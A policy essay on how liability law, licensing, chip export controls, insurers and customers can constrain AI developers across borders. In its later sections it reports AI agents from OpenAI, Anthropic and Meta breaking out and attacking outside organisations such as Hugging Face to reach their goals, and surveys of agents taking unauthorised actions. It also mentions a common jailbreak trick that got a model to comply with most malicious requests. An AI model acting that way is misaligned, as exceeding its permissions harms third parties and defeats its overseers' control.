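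This works less well for a chatbot that Europeans use on an American website, because there may be no importer. The EU's AI Act helps by requiring foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, who would probably also count as a representative under the directive. But the representative could be a small firm with few assets.

The directive also lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, they can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm, provided the victim shows that this is likely.

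Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data they don't use for work. A hospital or government agency can't claim after an AI agent breaks into its computers. The directive also doesn't cover a model that the developer is still testing internally, because the model isn't on the market. Except in countries that have removed this defence, developers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for frontier models, because their developers often don't understand why the models behave as they do.

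The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a carmaker builds a volunteer's free code into its cars, the carmaker, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in that code. Software doesn't qualify for the exemption just because users pay nothing for it, and a company that supplies software in return for users' personal data is generally acting commercially.

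The exemption's effect on open-weight models is less clear. A company may give away a model to attract customers to its paid cloud service, and courts will have to decide whether that is a commercial activity. Some licences also restrict what users may do, so those models may not count as open-source. Even if the publisher is liable, the AI Act excuses publishers of most open-source models, though not the most powerful ones, from appointing a representative. A European victim with a valid claim against a company in Hangzhou may therefore have no one in Europe to sue.

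### Why the EU dropped its AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. Individuals, companies and public bodies could all have used it. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's breach of duty had caused the system's harmful output.

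The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement. Critics had argued that the proposal overlapped with the new product rules and the AI Act. Axel Voss, the German member leading the European Parliament's work on it, said the withdrawal would benefit only large technology companies.

The announcement came in the same week that US Vice President JD Vance attacked European technology rules at a summit in Paris. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, denied that the Commission was cutting rules because of American pressure. Her denial is plausible, because the proposal had made little progress for more than two years.

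### Treaties for aircraft, oil and nuclear power

Governments have gone further for some industries whose accidents cross borders. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline on an international flight must pay for a passenger's death or injury without proof of fault, up to about $200,000. Above that amount, it can avoid liability only by proving that it wasn't negligent or that someone else was entirely to blame. Families can often sue in the country where the passenger lived, and airlines must carry insurance.

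Many victims of AI will have had no dealings with the developer. They will be less like airline passengers, who have bought tickets, than like people on the ground hit by a falling aircraft. In 1952 and 2009, governments wrote separate treaties to cover people on the ground, but most of the large aviation countries never joined them.

The oil spill treaties protect third parties. A tanker's owner is strictly liable for a spill up to a cap that depends on the ship's size, and must carry insurance that lets victims claim directly from the insurer. If the damage exceeds the cap or the owner can't pay, an international fund pays more, up to a combined total of roughly $280 million. In countries that join a supplementary fund, the total rises to about $1 billion. The money for both funds comes from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea in the member countries. Victims can sue in their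 own country's courts, and the other member countries must enforce the judgments.

The nuclear treaties put all liability on the plant's operator, even if a supplier made the faulty part. Victims normally sue in the country where the accident happened, the operator must have insurance, and governments add public money. In the most generous system, which covers much of western Europe, the operator is liable for at least €700 million and the total available is €1.5 billion. The Soviet Union did not belong to any such treaty in 1986 and paid other countries nothing for Chernobyl.

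### Which model fits AI

If all liability fell on one company, a victim wouldn't have to work out which firm was at fault in a chain of firms that had built on the same model. The nuclear treaties do this, but they depend on a fixed plant with a known operator. An open-weight model has thousands of operators, and an accident with an AI agent might count as happening where the server is or where the victim is.

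The oil fund seems a better fit. It pays even when nobody can identify the ship, as long as the oil came from one, and a similar AI fund could pay for an attack by an agent nobody can trace. Companies that receive oil finance the fund, so it doesn't need the consent of the country where a ship is registered. Members of an AI fund could likewise levy cloud companies and large users of AI on their own territory. More than 120 countries belong to the main oil fund, but the United States and mainland China don't. An AI fund could therefore probably operate without those two countries, though it couldn't make their courts enforce a judgment.

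A fund is better at compensating victims than at preventing harm. Oil companies pay according to how much oil they receive, not how careful they are. If an AI developer paid the same levy with or without the $40 million precaution, the levy would give the developer no reason to take the precaution. The fund could charge careless developers more, but then somebody would have to inspect developers to identify the careless ones.

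The caps also weaken deterrence. If a treaty made payment certain but limited it to $1 billion, the developer would expect to pay $10 million a year, still less than the $40 million cost of the precaution. The cap would have to be at least $4 billion for the expected payment to match that cost.

Losses from disasters have far exceeded the treaty limits. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, a Spanish court put the losses at more than €1.5 billion, but the treaties made only €171.5 million available. Japan sets no cap on nuclear liability, but the operator of the Fukushima plant survived only because the government financed its compensation payments, which now exceed 10 trillion yen (tens of billions of dollars).

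The Space Liability Convention of 1972, which already binds both the United States and China, requires a state to pay for any damage that an object it launched does on the ground, even if a private company built the object. The treaty sets no cap on the amount. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. A similar treaty for AI would make a government liable for damage its developers cause, which would give it a reason to regulate them. But no court can compel payment under the space treaty unless both states agree, and a superpower might refuse to pay a far larger claim.

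### Harm too large to pay for

None of these treaties could compensate people for a catastrophe that cost more than governments could raise, and nobody could sue after human extinction. As a partial answer, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. The developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe before a catastrophe could bankrupt it or leave no court to hear the case.

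Suppose the $10 billion disaster is ten times rarer than a near miss that causes $50 million in harm, and the same precaution prevents both. A court could add $1 billion to the damages for each near miss. If the developer had a 10% chance of a near miss each year and an 80% chance of having to pay for it, it would expect to pay $84 million a year for near misses. It would therefore take the precaution even with $2 billion in reachable assets.

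When the developer is abroad, the extra $1 billion in punitive damages is the part of an award that victims are least likely to collect. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce foreign punitive damages, and the Hague convention allows its members to refuse. American law doesn't permit punitive damages against a foreign state. Without them, the developer's expected payment for near misses falls to $4 million a year.

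## Licensing when models and chips cross borders

A licensing agency needs jurisdiction over an activity that it can refuse to permit. For AI, that could be operating as a developer, training a model, releasing it, using it, or buying the chips. The agency doesn't have to trace an accident or collect damages from a company abroad.

### What a licence can attach to

A developer would need a licence to build frontier models, much as a bank needs one to operate, and could lose it for carelessness. An American developer would stay covered even if it rented computers in Malaysia, because the licence applies to the company. But a developer in Hangzhou would not need to apply to an American agency, and if it published its weights, Americans could still use its model.

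A licensing requirement for training runs would apply above some amount of computing, such as the 10^26 operations in California's disclosure law. If the requirement covers only runs within the country, a company can avoid it by renting computers elsewhere. If it covers a domestic company's runs anywhere, officials would have to find out what the company does in foreign data centres. Neither version covers a model that a foreign company trains in its own country.

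A release licence can also cover models trained abroad, as long as the developer offers them to local customers. China's registration system for chatbots works roughly like this. Published weights are harder to control, because the developer may upload them only once, to a server in a third country, and users can then get copies from each other.

A licence for use applies to the hospital or bank that runs the model. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer rules at this stage, and these rules work best across borders because the hospital needs permission wherever it rents its computers and whether its model came from California, China or a free download. But criminals won't apply for a licence, and a foreign AI agent can break into the computers of a hospital that doesn't use AI.

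A government that can block chip exports can affect a foreign model before anyone trains it. But a company that can't buy the chips may still be able to rent time on them in another country. Chip licences also can't stop people from running published weights on chips they already own.

The United States also planned to license the export of model weights. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a January 2025 rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, covered the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026, a month after China proposed its own controls on exporting weights.

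### How the EU's AI Act reaches foreign providers

The AI Act applies to foreign companies that place AI on the EU market and to those whose systems produce output used there. The Act therefore covers an American firm that ranks job applicants for a German employer, even if the firm runs the software in Ohio.

The act doesn't require developers to get a license before releasing a general-purpose model. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 training operations, the level at which the act presumes it poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has powers like a licensing agency's only after release, when it can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

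Most foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU. The representative keeps the model's technical documents for ten years and shows them to the Commission on request. If the representative believes the developer is breaking the AI Act, it must resign and tell the Commission why. This gives officials someone to contact and possibly an early warning, but the representative can't make the developer change anything.

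If a company has no European property, a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, may be as hard to collect as damages. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, roughly €90 million in total since 2022, and it appears to have paid nothing. Excluding a developer from the European market is a stronger threat, but only if the developer earns money there.

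By late November 2026, nearly four months after gaining these powers, the Commission did not appear to have publicly fined a developer of a general-purpose model or removed a model from the market. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Blocking DeepSeek in Italy

Italy's action against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, under data protection law, is an earlier example of what blocking can do. In January 2025 the Italian authority asked the companies behind DeepSeek how they handled users' data. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app disappeared from Italian app stores on 29 January, and the next day the authority ordered the companies to stop processing Italians' data.

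By then, DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model under a licence that let anyone use and modify them. Microsoft and Amazon began offering R1 on their cloud services within days. The Italian order could still reduce the personal data going to China, which was the authority's concern, but it would have been much less effective if the concern had been the model's capabilities.

The Commission would have the same difficulty with a dangerous open-weight model. It could stop the developer from selling access and press European cloud companies to drop the model. Most lawful businesses would probably stop using it too, for fear of liability. But the developer can't delete copies people have already downloaded, and those copies will keep working without its help. Blocking therefore protects people mainly against careless use by companies that obey the law.

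### How far open-weight models lag

Licensing closed models only briefly delays the spread of their capabilities if an open-weight model soon matches them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The estimate uses an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and counts the months between a closed model's release and that of an open model that scores as well. In November 2024, using a different method, Epoch had estimated a lag of about a year.

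A model's average score across many benchmarks may not predict how well it helps with an attack. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a more direct comparison using cyber tasks and found that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind.

Neither estimate should be treated as a constant. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and a lag on cyber tasks is weak evidence about the lag in biology. Some developers also train heavily for well-known benchmarks, so their models may do worse on unfamiliar work, which would make the real lag longer. The estimates also compare release dates, but a closed developer may have had its model for months before selling it.

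### What a six-month hold protects

Suppose an American developer finishes a model in January that can find serious flaws in widely used software, and a licensing agency delays its release until July. If a foreign developer publishes an equally capable open model in May, the delay protects people for four months. In May and June, criminals can download the foreign model, while an American hospital still can't buy the American one to check its own systems.

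This assumes that the hold doesn't slow the foreign developer down. A hold could slow it, because developers can train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation, and a model that nobody can buy is much harder to distil. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Epoch and the UK institute measured the lag when most frontier models were on sale, so their figures already include whatever foreign developers gained from those models.

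If losing that help stretched the lag from four months to seven, the open model would arrive in August, and the hold would protect people for its full six months. If foreign developers could only copy, they would have to wait for the July release and would catch up in November. They are unlikely to depend entirely on copying, because Chinese developers also publish original research. Nobody seems to have measured how much of their progress depends on distillation, so an agency can't be confident that a six-month hold would protect people for more than four months.

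An agency can reduce the harm a hold does by exempting defenders. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to a model that was good at finding software flaws. The defenders then had time to repair their systems before attackers had an equally good tool.

A closed model also makes it possible to choose who gets access. The suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 was a drastic example. It was possible because the weights stay on servers the developer controls, whereas nobody could have cut off foreign users of a model whose weights had been published. But nationality is a crude measure of risk, because a rule based on it blocks a French engineer defending a hospital in Boston but not an American criminal. Foreigners who lose access also have a reason to switch to Chinese open-weight models,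 which no American agency can suspend.

### Chips as a chokepoint

Chips are easier to control than weights because they are physical and few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the finest circuits. These few suppliers are a chokepoint, so a state with power over them can control activity abroad. American export law also extends to foreign goods made with American technology, so Washington can require a licence for a chip that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States.

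Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department has expanded these controls "in fits and starts" since October 2022, but not all of them have become stricter. In a January press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the department would consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. President Trump had announced the month before that he would allow H200 sales.

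Chinese companies could also look for chips outside China. In May 2026 the department reminded exporters that they also needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries. According to Quartz (2026), the question was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had been able to get advanced chips there. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they already had.

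But a Chinese company didn't need a subsidiary with its own chips if it could rent someone else's. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had advised that supplying computing power was not an export, because the supplier sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Until November 2026, a Chinese developer might therefore have trained a model in a third country on American chips that it could not have bought for its own data centre.

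### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on 16 November 2026 to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Its stated purpose is to stop these companies from using American chips to train advanced models.

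The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on how many calculations a chip can do per second and at what precision. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take about 13 months to complete a training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and almost 11 years to reach California's 10^26. The limit is therefore low enough to prevent a company from training a frontier model on chips rented at one site. Data centres networked to share work count together towards the limit.

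National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs a licence if it starts supplying restricted companies above the threshold, even if its chips are already installed. Data centres that were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. Exporters are expected to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership, and a refusal to provide that information is a warning sign they must resolve before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that a customer from elsewhere also counts if it trains or provides models for a restricted company.

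Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt because the bureau considers them less of a threat to national security.

The rule also requires a licence for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau sees a high risk that they will be diverted. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except in transactions that involve only approved companies.

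Washington can't order a foreign government to police data centres, but it has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with consequences including import restrictions and tighter chip controls. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister had already said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

The rule's legal basis is less certain. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. A company could argue in court that the bureau has claimed a power Congress never granted. The rule is also too new for anyone to know how many data centres will apply for licences or how many violations officials will detect.

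China objected the day after the rule's release. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. On the day the rule took effect, President Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks (Global Times, 2026).

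This licence gives a government more power over developers in a rival state than any other considered here. It still doesn't make the United States a common regulator, because American developers don't need an equivalent licence to buy chips at home. Officials review applications for their effect on national security and foreign policy, and the rule doesn't require a Chinese company that obtains computing to test its models for safety. A government could in principle make such testing a condition of chip sales, but it would need a way to check compliance inside a foreign data centre.

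### What a few months are worth

Kapoor and Narayanan use "nonproliferation" to mean attempts to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they regard the chip controls in place in May 2026 as a modest intervention, but a poor way to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available. They argue that a government serious about that goal would also have to restrict open-weight models and paid access to capable closed ones, and might then want to control where researchers can move. They think all this would delay the spread by a few months, and that a breakthrough that made training much cheaper could undo the delay. They would rather work on resilience, such as by paying security experts to find flaws in hospital and power grid systems.

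One reply is that a few months can be very useful. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives companies 90 days to fix one before publishing the details, so four months is long enough for many repairs. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, since they think voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time and limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

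But writing a software fix takes less time than getting everyone to install it. Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack exploited that flaw on computers without the fix and disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts. A four-month hold on a model's release would help a software company much more than a hospital with old equipment, unless the government also paid for the hospital's upgrades. A hold therefore gives a country time to build resilience, and helps most if the country uses that time.

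The other reply is that AI does have a physical bottleneck, in chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The open-weight lag has shrunk while the controls have been in force, but that doesn't prove they failed, because nobody knows how far Chinese developers would have got with unlimited chips.

Chips are a weaker bottleneck than enriched uranium because a model has to be trained only once, while every bomb needs its own uranium. Export controls can delay training, but once the developer publishes the weights, other people need only enough chips to run the model.

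Training a language model to a given level of performance also takes less computing over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount needed halves about every eight months. If that continued for three years, 750 chips could train the equivalent of today's 10^26-operation model in about six months instead of almost 11 years. The most advanced models would be more capable by then, but a capability that is dangerous today would still be dangerous. On these figures, Kapoor and Narayanan are right that chip controls can't permanently deny a capability to other countries, but "a few months" may understate the delay for a developer with few chips of its own.

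Resilience helps no matter where a model was trained. A patched computer is harder to break into whether the attacker uses a licensed American model or a free Chinese one. But resilience can also depend on what other countries do. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, to stop someone from using AI's advice to make a pathogen. If one country requires its DNA suppliers to screen orders, a buyer they refuse may find a supplier abroad that doesn't.

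## Customers, insurers and investors as a check on foreign developers

A developer in Hangzhou doesn't need an American licence, but it may want American or German customers. If those customers would leave after its product caused harm, it has a reason to be careful even though no foreign regulator can give it orders. Market discipline can therefore work across borders, provided the developer has something to lose abroad.

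### What each kind of pressure needs

Customers can punish a developer only if they can trace harm to its product. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from Epic, an American maker of hospital software, that was meant to warn doctors about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Hospitals couldn't easily see the problem, and outside researchers exposed it by comparing the tool's warnings with patients' records.

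Customers must also be able to switch, as business users of AI generally can. *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, by the American payments company Ramp, describes the cost of moving between the two developers' models as "minimal". Finally, the seller must be able to fail, or at least to lose money that nobody will replace.

Insurers can act before an accident. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* suggests they ask a business which person is accountable for each AI agent and what stops the agent from reaching other systems. Businesses with poor answers may pay more or get less cover. But insurers need past claims or good tests to set a price. Investors can charge a careless developer more for capital, but they have little reason to unless they expect customers, courts or regulators to penalize it.

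Suppose a $10 million test cuts a developer's yearly chance of a serious accident from 5% to 1%, and an accident would drive away customers worth $1 billion in profit. The test saves an expected $40 million, so the developer runs it. If customers could trace only half of such accidents to the developer, the saving would fall to $20 million. If, in addition, only 40% of customers could switch developers, the saving would fall to $8 million, and the developer would skip the test.

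### Why foreign buyers want reliable AI

Optimists have a good argument that customers can act as a check on foreign developers. A government can order its own hospitals to use a domestic model, but it can't order foreign hospitals to buy it. A Chinese developer that wants to export has to overcome foreign buyers' doubts, and a few public failures could ruin years of work.

Chinese developers also compete with each other for private customers and capital. Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. State rivalry had not protected another start-up, 01.AI, from commercial failure. It gave up training the largest models a year before those listings because it couldn't afford to keep up.

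Businesses seem to hold back agents they don't trust. *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Das and Aryan, 2026) cites a survey of 500 large companies by Infosys and HfS Research. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Payment data suggest the same caution. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that Sunday's share of businesses' AI use on Ramp's platform fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. Agents working alone would run as much on Sundays as on other days, so employees are probably still starting and supervising most of the work.

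Brian Jackson (2026) extends the argument to countries in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the American think tank RAND. The paper argues that the winner of the AI race will be whoever gains the most after subtracting the costs of accidents. A country that develops advanced AI later but manages it better could overtake the leader. On this view, *g*, the gain from being lax while a rival is strict, could be negative in the long run.

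Many buyers seem to put up with a good deal of unreliability, though. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* describes a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals by Salt Labs, which belongs to a security vendor with an interest in alarming figures. Half said an agent at their organisation had taken, or might have taken, an unauthorised action in the past year, yet 86% of the organisations used agents. Only 17.5% could automatically stop one that misbehaved.

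### Reliability and harm to strangers

Customers will probably complain about an agent that deletes their database, but one that breaks into a stranger's server to finish a task may give them exactly the result they paid for. According to Mondaq, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 broke out because that was the most efficient way to reach their goal, not because they had malfunctioned.

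Buyers pay for reliability, meaning a product that does what they want without hurting them. They have much less reason to pay for the safety of third parties. Jackson's argument has the same gap, because a country that counts only its own losses can gain by letting others bear the harm from its accidents.

The interests of customers and strangers overlap to some extent. A developer that teaches its agents to stay within their permissions protects both, and a customer may fear a lawsuit or bad publicity if its agent attacks someone. The overlap is much smaller when criminals misuse a model. Stopping a model from helping terrorists make a pathogen does not improve the reports an office writes with it, and may make the service worse if the safeguards sometimes block harmless requests.

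### State support and military buyers

A state can weaken market discipline by compensating a developer for its losses. If a government covered 80% of the $1 billion in lost profit, the $10 million test would save the developer only $8 million.

China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion) in January 2025, and many Chinese cities give companies vouchers for computing. This support doesn't guarantee that the government will rescue a failing company. If a government spreads money among competing companies, each can still lose customers to the others, as 01.AI did. A single national champion would be much better protected if its failure would embarrass the government or leave the army without a supplier.

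The United States has faced the same temptation. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a government guarantee for the company's borrowing, then withdrew the idea after criticism. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied that there would be no bailout, because other frontier developers would take the place of any that failed. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that some industry officials now want the government to cover part of AI companies' liability. This would also give developers less reason to be careful, unless the government charged careless ones more.

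Military buyers have different priorities from hospitals. An army that expects to fight a rival may accept a less predictable system if it is faster, particularly if the people most likely to be hurt are foreigners. But commanders also want weapons they can control, so military demand doesn't always favour recklessness.

A government customer can penalise a developer for setting limits. In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was about who decides how the military uses a model, not about accidents. Anthropic was probably able to refuse because it had so many private customers. A developer that depended on sales to its country's military would have found refusing much harder.

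### Who uses Chinese open-weight models

The publisher of a free model has few sales to lose. If an accident would cost it only $50 million in profit, the $10 million test saves it $2 million. It may still care about its reputation if it sells other products. Alibaba, for example, gives away its Qwen models and sells cloud computing.

Chinese companies now lead in open language models. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 of these models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had reached 1.15 billion, compared with 723 million for American models. Using a wider range of models, Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of downloads over the past year at 41%.

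These figures show where developers are based, not where users are, so some of the downloads may come from China. Downloads are also a poor measure of use. An automated program can fetch the same small model thousands of times, while a company that downloads a model once can serve millions of people with it. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than ten billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models, accounted for about three-quarters of downloads.

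OpenRouter, an American service that passes users' requests to many models, measures use more directly by counting tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Lambert and Brand report that the Chinese share of open-model tokens there rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months. That share leaves out closed models, which many OpenRouter users choose. According to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025), Chinese open models averaged 13% of all tokens in 2025 and peaked at nearly 30%. Dataconomy adds that free promotions inflated the count for one Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5.

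American businesses seem to have adopted Chinese models more slowly. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* concludes that the models' growth among these businesses "may be overrated" and hasn't visibly hurt OpenAI or Anthropic. But Ramp tracks payments, so it misses companies that download Qwen for free, and companies that rent Qwen from an American cloud provider appear in its data as that provider's customers.

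Price and licence terms seem to matter more to users than safety. Ramp attributes the interest in Chinese models to cost. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports that Stanford researchers regard the models' generous licences as a strategy to speed up adoption abroad. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing centre found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The Chinese lead in downloads kept growing over the following six months. Most of the growth came from Qwen, so it doesn't show that users ignored the warning about DeepSeek, but there is little sign that they became warier of Chinese models in general.

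### Governments that refuse to buy

Governments are large customers too, and several have refused to use DeepSeek. Taiwan told its public agencies to avoid it in January 2025, and Australia removed it from government devices a few days later. The Czech government banned it from the state administration that July. All three cited security, particularly the risk that the Chinese state could obtain their data. South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of the app in February and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek changed how it handled personal data.

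These bans give a developer a reason to protect data, or to persuade foreigners that its government can't get that data, but little reason to test whether its model would help a criminal make a weapon. An agency that runs the published weights on its own computers doesn't have to send any data to China, so a government worried only about data could allow this use even if the model's other safeguards were poor. Because the bans target a supplier from a rival state, better safety tests might not win the customer back.

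### What insurers exclude

Insurers can put pressure on a foreign developer through its customers. If a German hospital's insurer charges more when the hospital uses a poorly tested model, the developer loses sales, wherever it is based. Before selling AI policies, underwriters often run simulated tests, which Hindustan Times describes as a de facto audit of the technology.

So far such policies are small. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, while insurers who specialise in AI think the biggest developers could be liable for tens of billions of dollars or more. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the newspaper that these developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

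Other insurers are preparing to exclude AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional clauses from the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording. The clauses remove cover for harms from generative AI, such as physical injury, property damage and defamation. The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. According to Insurance News, most insurers worldwide use the office's wording, so an American clause could affect an Australian company that uses a Chinese model.

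Nobody seems to know how many insurers have adopted the clauses. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* found in August 2026 that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their policies instead of excluding AI. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to sell insurers evidence about AI risk, said in November that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that it will advise clients to buy elsewhere if an insurer excludes AI.

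When insurers exclude all AI losses from their policies, customers become more careful about using AI because they have to bear those losses themselves. But the exclusion applies equally to well-tested and carelessly developed models, so it doesn't reward the better developer. Only an insurer that sells cover and varies the price with the model's risk can reward that developer.

Insurance also works poorly when the victim has no dealings with the developer. According to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an article by the British law firm Stewarts, the victim's own cyber policy may well pay after an attack by an AI agent. The victim's premium may then rise while the developer's stays the same, unless the victim's insurer can recover the money in court. Many policies now exclude state-sponsored attacks, so a business hit by a rival government's agent might have no cover.

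### Customers and investors after the July incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents in which their agents had attacked outside organisations, not the companies' own customers. These incidents are a good test of whether buyers care strongly about harm to strangers, because if they do, some should have stopped buying from these companies.

Few seem to have done so. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the share of American businesses on its platform paying Anthropic rose by 0.34 percentage points in August, to 43.8%. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that OpenAI's share rose by 1.12 points in September, to 40.6%. By October, Anthropic's share had reached 44.8% and OpenAI's was unchanged.

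These figures count any company that pays for even one subscription, so they would miss customers who stayed but bought less. Spending on tokens stalled in August and September, and spending on Anthropic's fell by 13% in September. But the number of tokens that businesses used kept rising, and Ramp mainly blames lower prices. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that total AI spending then reached a new peak in October. Customers may also have stayed because both leading suppliers had disclosed incidents, so switching between them would have achieved little. According to *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026), security companies were telling businesses to add their own controls instead of trusting the developer's.

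OpenAI and Anthropic had no public share price that summer. The nearest substitute was the share price of SoftBank, a Japanese group and one of OpenAI's largest investors. It fell 10.7% on 14 September, according to Mint's *SoftBank share price tumbles 14%*, which lists AI security breaches among several worries. The fall came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, but on the first trading day after Sam Altman backed a slowdown and ruled out listing OpenAI's shares in 2026. Euronews' *SoftBank shares plunge as calls grow to slow AI development* (2026) linked the fall to the calls for a slowdown.

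If that was the main cause, investors were punishing caution. But Dan Baker, an analyst at Morningstar quoted in Chan (2026), *Asian shares are mixed and OpenAI investor SoftBank shares plunge*, thought investors feared that regulators would slow AI down, and perhaps that further losses of control would too. The second fear gives a developer a reason to prevent incidents, but it depends partly on governments being willing to act. Lenders were less worried. SoftBank sought $10 billion for its OpenAI investment and borrowed $11.87 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026), *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*.

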